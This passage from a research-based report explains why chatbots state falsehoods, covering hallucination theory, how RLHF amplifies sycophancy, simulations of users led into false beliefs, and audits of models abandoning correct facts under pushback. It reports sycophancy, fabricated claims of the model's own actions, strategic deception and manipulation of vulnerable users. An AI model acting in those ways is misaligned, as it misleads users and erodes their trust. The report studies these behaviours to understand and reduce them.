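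Others prefer plainer words, such as Willison's "lies" or the blogger Scott Alexander's "guesses". "Lies" is a good warning because even someone who took ChatGPT for a search engine would understand it at once. But it suggests that the model knows the truth and is hiding it, so a user might expect to get it by pressing harder. "Guesses" fits the patent number, and it agrees with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests reward guessing. It doesn't fit the toolmaker, because a model that repeats what every book says is not guessing. People who guess also usually know they are guessing and can say so, whereas the chatbot gave the patent number in the same tone as everything else.

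### Who is speaking?

All these words imply a speaker. Marks and colleagues propose that a chatbot involves both an author and a character, which readers tend to confuse. They call their account the persona selection model and credit the idea to several earlier writers.

On this account, a language model learns during pretraining to write many characters, because predicting a story or an argument on a forum requires some grasp of what each participant knows and wants. In one example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of something that David knows and Linda doesn't. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when someone chats with Claude.

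If a model writes the Assistant as an author writes a character, a false sentence has two possible explanations. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and have meant the character to be wrong, or may be mistaken too. Marks and colleagues think that when an assistant miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", the underlying model probably lacks the correct count. The error about the toolmaker would also be the model's. Sycophancy could instead belong to the character, if the model can produce a more accurate answer but writes an Assistant who likes to agree.

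It may take both explanations to account for the invented patent number. The model doesn't have the number, but the Assistant is a knowledgeable character who would be expected to know it, so the model makes one up. Marks and colleagues report stranger inventions that fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and tie. No developer would have wanted these claims, but they make sense if the model was drawing on human characters, who can own laptops and wear blazers.

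The account also implies that training a model to tell small, convenient untruths could have wider effects. If a developer wants to keep a system prompt secret, Marks and colleagues advise training the model to say that it can't reveal the prompt, because training it to claim ignorance would teach it to portray the Assistant as willing to lie. If they are right, a developer who only wanted to protect a trade secret could install a disposition to mislead.

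The account's weakness is that it can explain almost any mistake after the event. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an actor with contradictory stage directions. That explanation is possible, but nothing in the exchange confirms it. Researchers can't tell an author's error from a character's without separate evidence of what the model has learned. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and they leave open whether the model might have goals of its own apart from the Assistant's.

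The distinction matters to a reader because changing the conversation may remove a character's error, as Gemini's differing responses to Brooks's theory suggest. An author's error should remain whatever the wording, because no version of the Assistant can supply a fact the model never learned.

Another argument is that a chatbot's sentences are not testimony. When a friend tells you that a shop is shut, she vouches for it, and you can reproach her if she made it up. A chatbot can't vouch for what it says, so its statements don't give you that kind of reason to believe them. The persona selection model, which likens a chatbot to a character in a story, lends support to this view. A detective in a novel may state the time of a train, but that gives you no reason to believe it unless the author checked the timetable. Bender and colleagues, whose "stochastic parrots" argument the 2023 survey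 summarises, go further and claim that a model trained only on text produces the form of communication without any meaning.

Even if generated text isn't testimony, it can still be evidence. A thermometer reading isn't testimony either, but people trust it because thermometers have a good record. A chatbot's record, however, varies greatly with the question. A model may be nearly perfect on capital cities and very unreliable on obscure patents, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is true. Readers need to know how accurate the model is on that kind of claim, and they seldom do.

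### Testing the three sources

The division into installed dispositions, learned world models and invented content works only if we can tell the three apart. One useful definition counts an error as a hallucination if the model produced it itself rather than inheriting it from its data. The test is whether the error would have occurred even if the training text had been flawless. If the gardening books had been correct, the model would not have made the error about the toolmaker. But it could still have made up the patent number, because the patent never existed and flawless text might not mention it.

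By this test, "vegetative electron microscopy" clearly belongs to the learned world model, even though no scientist in the 1950s wrote the phrase. DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is an error the model produced itself, though "invention" is an odd name for a counting mistake that was much the same every time.

Guessing is harder to classify because the model's readiness to answer may be an installed disposition while the answer itself is invented. Both labels can therefore apply to the same sentence. The remedies also differ, since a developer could prevent a false patent number either by training the model to abstain or by giving it access to the patent register.

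Some habits don't come from the developer. The 2023 survey reports that models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed poorly educated, perhaps because human writing contains the same pattern. It also describes early experiments in which larger models were more sycophantic but further reinforcement learning did not make them more so, and it suggests that sycophancy may be a sophisticated form of imitation. The later GPT-4o update shows that post-training can increase sycophancy, but not that it creates sycophancy from nothing. An installed disposition may often be a habit that the model learned from people and the developer then strengthened.

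A falsehood that a system repeats from a live web search fits none of the three definitions. The model did not learn it in training, no developer installed it, and a source supports it. It most resembles an error in the learned world model, since other people made it first, but it is easier to fix because someone can correct the page without retraining the model. Evans and colleagues trace falsehoods to developers, to the people who instruct a system, and to outside sources of misleading information, and they would impose no penalty for the last. That seems right when a careful search would have found the same falsehood. If the system chose an anonymous website over the patent register, the fault also lies in its disposition for choosing sources.

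### The border with strategic deception

Sycophancy could also become more deliberate. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The same sentence could arise in three ways. The model may lack the facts and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have contrary evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve.

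To establish strategic deception, Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the user as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output for this reason. They think most current sycophancy is plausibly a side effect of training. But a model that understood its own situation well enough might agree with people to get good ratings.

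Evans and colleagues use a different definition, under which an AI system lies when it makes a false statement that has been strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no pressure towards truth. They suggest imagining different circumstances and asking whether the statement would change with the facts or with what benefits the speaker. If the man had credited his uncle with the saw, a sycophantic chatbot would have congratulated him on his uncle, because its answer depends on what the user says and not on the history of the saw. If training also rewards agreement, a strong enough case of sycophancy could count as a lie under this definition, even without any plan behind it.

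Researchers can't tell from an answer alone whether a model planned to mislead. Shi and colleagues list several ways to investigate, including changing what the model stands to gain, reading its written reasoning, and examining its internal representations. They accept that some cases will be mixed, with a weak goal partly influencing the output. They also cite a worrying result from Williams and colleagues, in which models optimised on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with others. This behaviour is more selective than ordinary flattery, but it doesn't prove that the models had a plan, since a trained habit can also respond to signs of vulnerability.

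### Two other classifications

Shi and colleagues sort misleading output by how goal-directed it is, what it misrepresents and how it does so. A system may misrepresent the world, its own certainty, its reasoning, its sources or its abilities. In strategic deception, it may also misrepresent its future commitments and its objectives. A system may mislead through fabrication (saying something false), omission (leaving out something relevant) or "pragmatic distortion" (saying something true with misleading framing or emphasis).

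This scheme classifies all three errors about the saw as fabricated claims about the world with no sign of a goal. It therefore can't replace a classification by source, which separates errors that need different remedies. But it does draw attention to answers that mislead without containing a false sentence. If the man asked a chatbot who invented the saw, it might reply that his grandfather was "a central figure in its early history". That could be true if the grandfather was a successful salesman, but the man would still come away believing that his grandfather invented the saw.

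Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. All of them test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. The reason is partly practical. To test for omission, someone has to specify what the model should have said, and to test for distortion, someone has to judge what a reader would infer. The counts depend on how the researchers coded each benchmark, but changing a few disputed cases would not remove the imbalance. If a developer told a model to leave out its caveats, as one of Anthropic's 2024 system prompts did for widely repeated information, most of these benchmarks would not be designed to detect the loss.

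*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) starts from the effects on people and society. It describes three ways AI could make people collectively worse at forming accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, "cognitive offloading" (leaving one's thinking to the machine), and feedback loops between people and AI systems. It lists sycophancy among the unintentional harms of persuasion. In this classification, errors from different sources can lead to the same harm, because a person who has stopped checking answers will accept an inherited mistake as readily as an invented number.

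Feedback loops can also move an error from one source to another. Suppose the man with the saw puts the patent number on a family history website, other sites copy it, and a developer later collects those pages as training text. The next model might learn from human writing the number that an earlier model made up, and give it every time.

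## Mathematical models of why the errors arise

Language models repeat what is common in their training text, which is why a made-up patent number could pass from one model to the next. A short calculation shows why they do this. Researchers have similar arguments for why models invent content, why they are sycophantic, and why users end up believing chatbots. All of these arguments are simplified, and their conclusions depend on assumptions that real chatbots only partly meet.

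### Errors that many people repeat

During pretraining, the model's penalty for each prediction depends on the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the model expected the text and very large when the model had almost ruled it out. Suppose that 80% of passages about the origin of the pruning saw credit the famous toolmaker, and the other 20% credit the true inventor. If the model gives the toolmaker a probability p, its average penalty is

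0.8 × (−ln p) + 0.2 × (−ln(1 − p))

The average penalty is lowest when p is 0.8, at about 0.50. A model that gave the true inventor a probability of 99% would have an average penalty of 3.69, more than seven times as high. Training would push that model away from the truth until its probabilities matched the proportions in the text.

A system that samples would then name the toolmaker about 80% of the time. A system that always chose the most likely text would name him every time, so the minority's correct answer would never appear. Many systems have a setting, called temperature, that allows behavior between these two. At half the normal temperature, the system would name the toolmaker 94% of the time.

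Inconsistent mistakes have a different effect. Suppose that 40% of passages give the right year for the saw, and six wrong years appear in 10% each. Sampling would produce a wrong year 60% of the time, but always choosing the most likely text would produce the right year.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training itself favours the truth. He trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions all followed a consistent false rule, and the models gave the correct solutions between 44% and 49% of the probability. This share was below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When four-fifths of the solutions followed the false rule, the models assigned the false solution a higher probability in 90% of comparisons.

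In another version, the errors were random. The largest of his main models, with 86 million adjustable connection strengths, assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions, although half of its training text was wrong. Smaller models did not favour the correct solutions. Training therefore favoured the truth modestly over random errors but not over a consistent error, probably because a model can learn a consistent error as a rule but can't predict random ones. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not favour the originals.

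These results support the frequency argument, but they come from one researcher's preprint, and even his largest models were far smaller than commercial ones. With one variant of the false rule, the models shifted somewhat toward the truth, and he can't explain why. A large model might also detect a contradiction that a small one would miss, such as the toolmaker having been a child when the first such saws went on sale.

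The 80% figure is an average over many kinds of writing, but a model predicts each passage from the words before it. Suppose seven-eighths of the passages come from gardening books, which name the toolmaker 90% of the time, and one-eighth from specialist journals, which name him 10% of the time. The overall share is still 80%. But the model would name the toolmaker about 90% of the time if the question were phrased like a gardening column, and about 10% of the time if it were phrased like a query to a tool historian. Similarly, if post-training makes the Assistant write more like a specialist, its answers may improve even though the model has learned nothing new about saws.

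### Facts too rare to learn

The frequency argument doesn't explain the patent number, which no passage contains. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala dealt with facts of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain.

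Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing says that the share of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item from the same source will be new. About 20% of the time, then, the next statement would be about someone whose birthday hasn't appeared in the text. A calibrated model has to give these unseen birthdays about 20% probability in total, because that is how common they are. But it has no information about which dates are right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% will go to false statements.

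Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate the general result, which in words is

rate of invention ≥ share of facts not seen in training − miscalibration − a small correction

The correction is small if plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. For example, if 20% of facts are missing from the training text and the model's miscalibration is 5 percentage points, the model must invent content at a rate of about 15% or more.

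The proof assumes that everything in the training text is true. This makes the result stronger, since false text would add errors. The proof also assumes that all plausible statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned long multiplication can work out a product it has never seen. Patent numbers are in between, because the patent office issues them in sequence, so knowing the year narrows the range without identifying the number.

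### Writing compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues extended this result in 2025 to cover questions from users, answers such as "I don't know", and other kinds of error. They compared writing a valid answer with recognising one, which ought to be easier. Their imaginary test, called Is-It-Valid, is made up of half valid statements and half errors chosen at random.

The proof turns the language model into a judge for this test. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. Whenever the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error more than the cut-off probability, so the model will sometimes write it. When the judge rejects a valid statement, the reasoning depends on calibration. A calibrated model writes statements from below the cut-off about as often as they occur in real text.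 Since valid statements are few and each of those below the cut-off has a tiny probability, most of what the model writes there will be errors. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 possible errors, so the middle term is about half a percentage point. A calibrated model that misjudged 10% of such a test would give a false birthday at least 19% of the time.

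A model can misjudge because a fact is rare, but also because the model is too simple for the task. In the 1980s, language models commonly predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half of these sentences begin with "He" instead, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

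Kalai and colleagues explain DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in a similar way. Models receive text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Reasoning can help in such cases because the answer can be worked out from the question, unlike a stranger's birthday.

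How well this result applies to chatbots depends on their calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. The lower bound is therefore more informative about base models than about chatbots, and it does not settle why chatbots still invent things.

### What a guess is worth

Kalai and colleagues use simple arithmetic to argue that tests reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If graders deducted three points for each mistake, the same answer would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and the model would do better to abstain.

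| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | Mistakes cost three points | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | 0 |

Right-or-wrong grading rewards even a random birthday, though very slightly.

If a mistake loses k points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds k ÷ (k + 1). A tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at t ÷ (1 − t), which is 1 point for 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold in each question's instructions, and to do so in the main tests that developers already use, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence compared with all the others.

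They reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth had a more detailed marking scheme, but "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented content. The scoring argument became the title of the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

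The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows how a model could get the best score. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly developers train their models towards such scores, and how much less the models would invent if the scoring changed. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores higher than an admission of ignorance when the search finds nothing.

### Whether invention is inevitable

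Kalai and colleagues argue that language models can avoid hallucinating, contrary to what the title of the 2024 paper suggests. Anyone could build one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem doesn't apply to this system because it isn't calibrated in the required sense. "I don't know" is far more common in its answers than in its training text.

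Das and Srivastava found that, in the 2024 framework, giving up calibration is not enough to avoid invention. In their terms, a model "innovates" if it has any chance of producing a statement that was not in its training text. Suppose that unseen plausible statements outnumber the true ones by a thousand to one. A model that innovates then has at least a 99.9% chance of being able to produce a falsehood. If 30% of its output is new, there is a 95% probability that at least 29.4% of its output is false. Choosing the new statements differently doesn't help. If the model spreads its probability over many of them, nearly all will be false, and if it puts everything on one, that one will almost certainly be false.

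The result, however, relies on an unusual definition of falsehood, in which a statement is false if it never occurs in the source the training text was drawn from. A correct sum that nobody had written down would count as a hallucination. The result also depends heavily on assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava tested the idea with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the rate of new output closely tracked the rate of hallucination. But the judges decided only whether each output could be a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment is weak evidence about chatbots.

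The database system is consistent with this result, because it never innovates. "I don't know" is hardly a new statement.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes the broader claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model a computer can run. The proof lists all such models and all possible questions, matches each model with a question, and defines the right answer to that question as something other than what the model says. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. But these answers are chosen to make each model wrong, unlike the facts about saws and birthdays. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it shows that no model can answer everything correctly, not that every model must state falsehoods.

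A developer could therefore prevent a model from inventing content, but only by making it decline many questions, including some it would have answered correctly. Researchers have to measure how often current models invent content and how often they abstain.

### How training amplifies agreement

In the usual form of RLHF, training raises the model's reward but also penalises it for drifting away from the original model. The number β sets the strength of that penalty. With perfect optimisation, the result is

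new probability = original probability × exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

The exponential comes from balancing the reward against the penalty. Suppose a model can either agree with the man about his grandfather or correct him. As probability shifts towards agreement, the expected reward rises at a rate equal to the difference in reward between the two replies. The penalty rises at a rate equal to β times the distance the log odds of agreeing have already moved from their original value. Training stops when the two rates are equal, so the log odds move by the difference in reward divided by β.

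If the original model agrees 30% of the time, agreement earns one extra unit of reward, and β is 0.5, then the formula multiplies the weight of agreement by exp(2), or about 7.4. That weight rises from 0.3 to about 2.2 while the weight of correction stays at 0.7, so the new probability of agreement becomes about 76%. It would be 54% with a β of 1 and 96% with a β of 0.25.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference in reward into the probability that people will prefer one answer to the other. A difference of one unit means that people prefer the agreeable reply 73% of the time. If they preferred it only 55% of the time, the difference would be 0.2 units, but strong optimisation (a β of 0.1) would still raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 76%.

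The formula also shows how post-training can correct or worsen an error in the learned world model. Suppose the original model names the famous toolmaker 80% of the time and β is 0.5. If naming the true inventor earns two more units of reward, the toolmaker's share falls to about 7%. But if the people comparing answers have read the gardening books and favour the toolmaker by one unit, his share rises to 97%.

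Because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, it assigns zero probability to any reply that the original model would never give. Under this formula, RLHF can only strengthen or weaken existing habits. A rare habit may also stay fairly rare. For example, with one extra unit of reward and a β of 0.5, agreement that starts at 1% rises only to 7%.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training increases agreement if the model can give many different replies. Agreement increases on a given prompt exactly when the average of exp(reward ÷ β) is higher among replies that agree with the user than among replies that correct the user. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so 0.5 here is 2 in their paper.) If the penalty for drift is strong, this amounts to comparing the average rewards, but if it is weak, a few replies with exceptionally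 high rewards can decide the outcome.

For example, suppose that every correction gets a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing replies get nothing and the tenth, which is charming, gets 3. Agreeing replies average only 0.3, so a developer who compared the averages would expect training to make them less common. With a β of 5, their share does fall, but only very slightly from 30%. With a β of 0.5, it rises to 87%, because training makes the charming replies much more likely.

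Shapira and his co-authors tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to endorse the false belief on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely to on the others.

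These results support the theory's prediction about direction. The reward models also scored corrections higher than agreement on most prompts, so a developer could see accuracy improve overall while sycophancy got worse on a large minority of questions. The generated replies may not be typical, because the researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct. Experiments on training address the separate question of whether human preference data favour agreement.

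Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that a reward encourages sycophancy more when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating, so the conjecture, if correct, would help explain why adding those clicks to the reward in April 2025 made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

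They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the simple example, the penalty would be one unit and agreement would return to 30%. They prove that, among all the changes that stop training from increasing agreement, this one alters the trained model least. The penalty would not reduce agreement below the original 30%. It also requires software that can recognise these endorsements, which is difficult when they are only implied.

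The theory assumes a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons and an optimiser that reaches the best possible solution. Real training has neither, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

The last of these arguments concerns the person reading the answers. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told, and found that even she can become convinced of a falsehood. This suggests that a person need not be careless to end up believing in a levitation beam after weeks of talking to a chatbot, as Allan Brooks did.

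In the simulation, the user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. The claim is in fact true, but she starts out undecided, with a probability of 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot obtains two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
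3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

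The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever became at least 99% confident in the falsehood. Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she reaches that threshold once the replies supporting the falsehood outnumber those against it by 12.

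This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. At that point the chatbot's replies conveyed no information about vaccines and only strengthened whichever opinion the user expressed at the start, which was false half the time. The chatbot does not aim to convince the user of any particular view, so this is a clear case of misleading without intent.

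Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of sycophantic ones. It too led some users to the falsehood, but significantly fewer at every level of error, so false information alone doesn't account for the result. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas sycophantic errors follow the user's belief. This makes the user more likely to repeat that belief and receive further support for it.

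They then limited the sycophantic chatbot to true statements. Spirals became less common but still increased with sycophancy, significantly so even at 10%, because the chatbot could still choose which truth to report. With two pieces of evidence, at least one will favour the falsehood 64% of the time, whereas an impartial reply would favour it only 40% of the time. The user assumes the chosen piece of evidence was picked at random and gives it too much weight. Preventing a sycophantic system from inventing content would therefore not be enough to stop it from misleading people.

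Warning the user helped much more than Brooks's experience might suggest, since he suspected flattery and carried on. The warned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, and she estimates this from its replies while also judging the claim. She spiralled much less often than the unwarned user at every level of sycophancy. Her rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it declined when 60% or more were, because such constant agreement is easy to detect.

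When the researchers combined both measures, the warned user was more vulnerable to the truthful sycophant than to the one that made things up. They suggest that sycophancy is harder for her to notice when it relies on selective truths. Spirals were still rarer than among unwarned users.

Probability theory limits how often the warned user can be badly misled. Because she starts at even odds and has a correct picture of how the chatbot might behave, she can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. That would still be a lot of people for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but the risk to each of them is small. The limit doesn't apply to the unwarned user, because she reasons correctly from a mistaken assumption about the chatbot.

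Chandra and his co-authors treat their rational user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That seems right for the warned user, but not for the unwarned one, who accepts every reply as impartial evidence. Someone who distrusted chatbots without knowing why might do better. The simulated user also has no other source of information, whereas Brooks escaped by asking a second chatbot. The researchers chose the starting belief and the strength of the evidence arbitrarily. They report that a user who starts out more confident in the truth is less likely to spiral, although the differences between the chatbots remain. Experiments such as one by Batista and Griffiths can test whether real people respond to selective agreement in this way.

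## Audits of how models treat users, politics and commerce

In that last simulation, the researchers set how often the chatbot agreed with its user. To measure how often real chatbots do so, researchers run audits, in which they give finished models prepared prompts and score the answers. Audits can also test for other installed dispositions, such as a political slant, silence on subjects a government dislikes, or a preference for a sponsor's products.

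### Giving up correct facts

In November 2026 UNESCO published a report by University College London on how well AI models inform people about climate change. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* describes its sycophancy experiment, in which researchers asked 15 models neutral questions about climate science, then disputed the correct answers or presented plausible fabrications. About 90% of the models' initial answers were correct. Under repeated objections their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, and every model eventually endorsed falsehoods. Some agreed, for example, that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

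All 15 models gave way, but a drop of that size leaves accuracy between 55% and 59%, so they kept most of their correct answers. Press accounts also disagree about a second figure. Hindustan Times reports that models moved away from the facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that roughly eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement. Das's version fits the other numbers better, because giving up eight in ten correct answers would have lowered accuracy by about 70 points. If she is right, the first mild objection lowered accuracy by 25 to 28 points, and all later pushback lowered it by only six or seven more.

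A mild objection contains almost no evidence, so these reversals are hard to explain as reasonable changes of mind. *What Research Says About "AI Sycophancy"* (Iyer, 2025) summarises SycEval, an audit of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on mathematics and medical questions. Objections that cited a source, and so appeared to contain evidence, were the most likely to lead a model to a wrong answer. SycEval's headline figure is sycophancy in 58% of interactions, but this includes cases where the user was right and the model corrected itself.

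A journalist's informal trial after the UNESCO report had a different outcome. For TechRadar's *I tried arguing with AI about climate change*, he put four climate questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. He answered each reply with a slightly inaccurate claim, then claimed to be an expert, then cited a study he had made up. When these failed, he accused the chatbots of gaslighting him and threatened to leave. None of the three abandoned the scientific position. Copilot said it could not find his study and asked for evidence instead of credentials. Gemini kept its answers but apologised for seeming dismissive and called his views valid. ChatGPT told him early on that he was "partly right" about false claims, and apologised after the threats for being too defensive.

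One person's trial of three products can't overturn an audit of 15 models, but it does raise the question of how to score ChatGPT's "partly right". A grader who looks only for explicit endorsement of the false claim would pass ChatGPT, even though the user might well leave thinking he had won the argument.

### Scoring a half-hearted correction

Several audits from 2026 try to address such answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labels individual phrases instead of whole replies. Its prompts, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, come from imaginary users who state something false while seeking information. In all five languages, the models tended to bury their corrections among affirming and indirect phrases. If the man with the pruning saw reads "What a wonderful family history! Some sources do credit other makers", he has technically received a correction, but a grader who marks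 the whole reply as correct or incorrect would miss how weak it is.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), which tests models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, draws a related distinction between models that change their stance when a user sounds sceptical and models that change only their style. Stating the same conclusion more gently is often polite. It misleads people only if they mistake the gentler tone for doubt, and testing whether they do requires human readers.

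Models can also switch from a correct answer to uncertainty. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) took its questions from online searches and added users' mistaken beliefs. It counted cases where a correct answer turned into the user's error separately from cases where it turned into "I'm not sure". Letting the models reason before answering made them less likely to go from correct to uncertain, but more likely to go from uncertain to wrong. Instructions to avoid sycophancy reduced several kinds of shift towards the user's error, but sometimes made models abandon correct answers for uncertainty. A developer who counted only wrong answers would see an improvement and overlook the users who no longer got a usable answer.

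### Taking the user's side

Many questions have no answer that a grader can look up. If someone asks how to deal with a difficult colleague, for example, a chatbot might accept that the colleague is difficult without having heard the other side. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called ELEPHANT for such cases. The paper defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face" too much, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others.

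The researchers took 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o then judged whether each human or model reply showed each of four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
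| Suggesting only ways to cope, not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The abstract's claim that models preserve face "47% more than humans" is the average gap, in percentage points, between the columns. That average includes comforting words and hedges, which are mostly style and need not give anyone a false belief. It also includes accepting the user's assumptions, which can give someone a false belief, but people did that in 60% of their replies too. In one example, a longboarder who had nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for regaining confidence, while a human reply pointed out that the fear was healthy.

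Cheng and colleagues tested models' moral judgements on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took the top comment as the forum's verdict. The models cleared the writer in 42% of the cases where the forum had found fault, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. One writer had failed to find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top commenter replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

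The forum is a debatable standard, since people who enjoy judging strangers may be harsher than most. But the researchers counted any acknowledgement of wrongdoing as agreement with the forum, so 42% is probably an underestimate by the forum's standard. Three human annotators checked 750 of GPT-4o's labels across the five measures, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority more than 83% of the time on each measure.

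A later version of the test relies less on the forum. It tells the same conflict twice, once from each party's point of view. A model that clears both parties is siding with whoever is writing, and researchers can detect this without deciding who was right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 such pairs, along with 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, to compare chat apps with the direct connections that programmers use. It reports that sycophancy differs between the two, which matters for audits generally. Researchers usually test through the programmers' connection because it is easy to automate, but the public uses the apps, which come with the company's own system prompt, so an audit of one may not describe the other.

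The eight models in the first ELEPHANT study are now old, but Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Science* found some degree of sycophancy in all 11 leading systems it tested. Rankings of individual models are less reliable. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of their models and noted that SycEval had ranked Gemini the most sycophantic. Both results could be right, because SycEval tested a different Gemini model, 1.5 Pro, and used factual questions instead of personal ones.

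### Users who reveal their views indirectly

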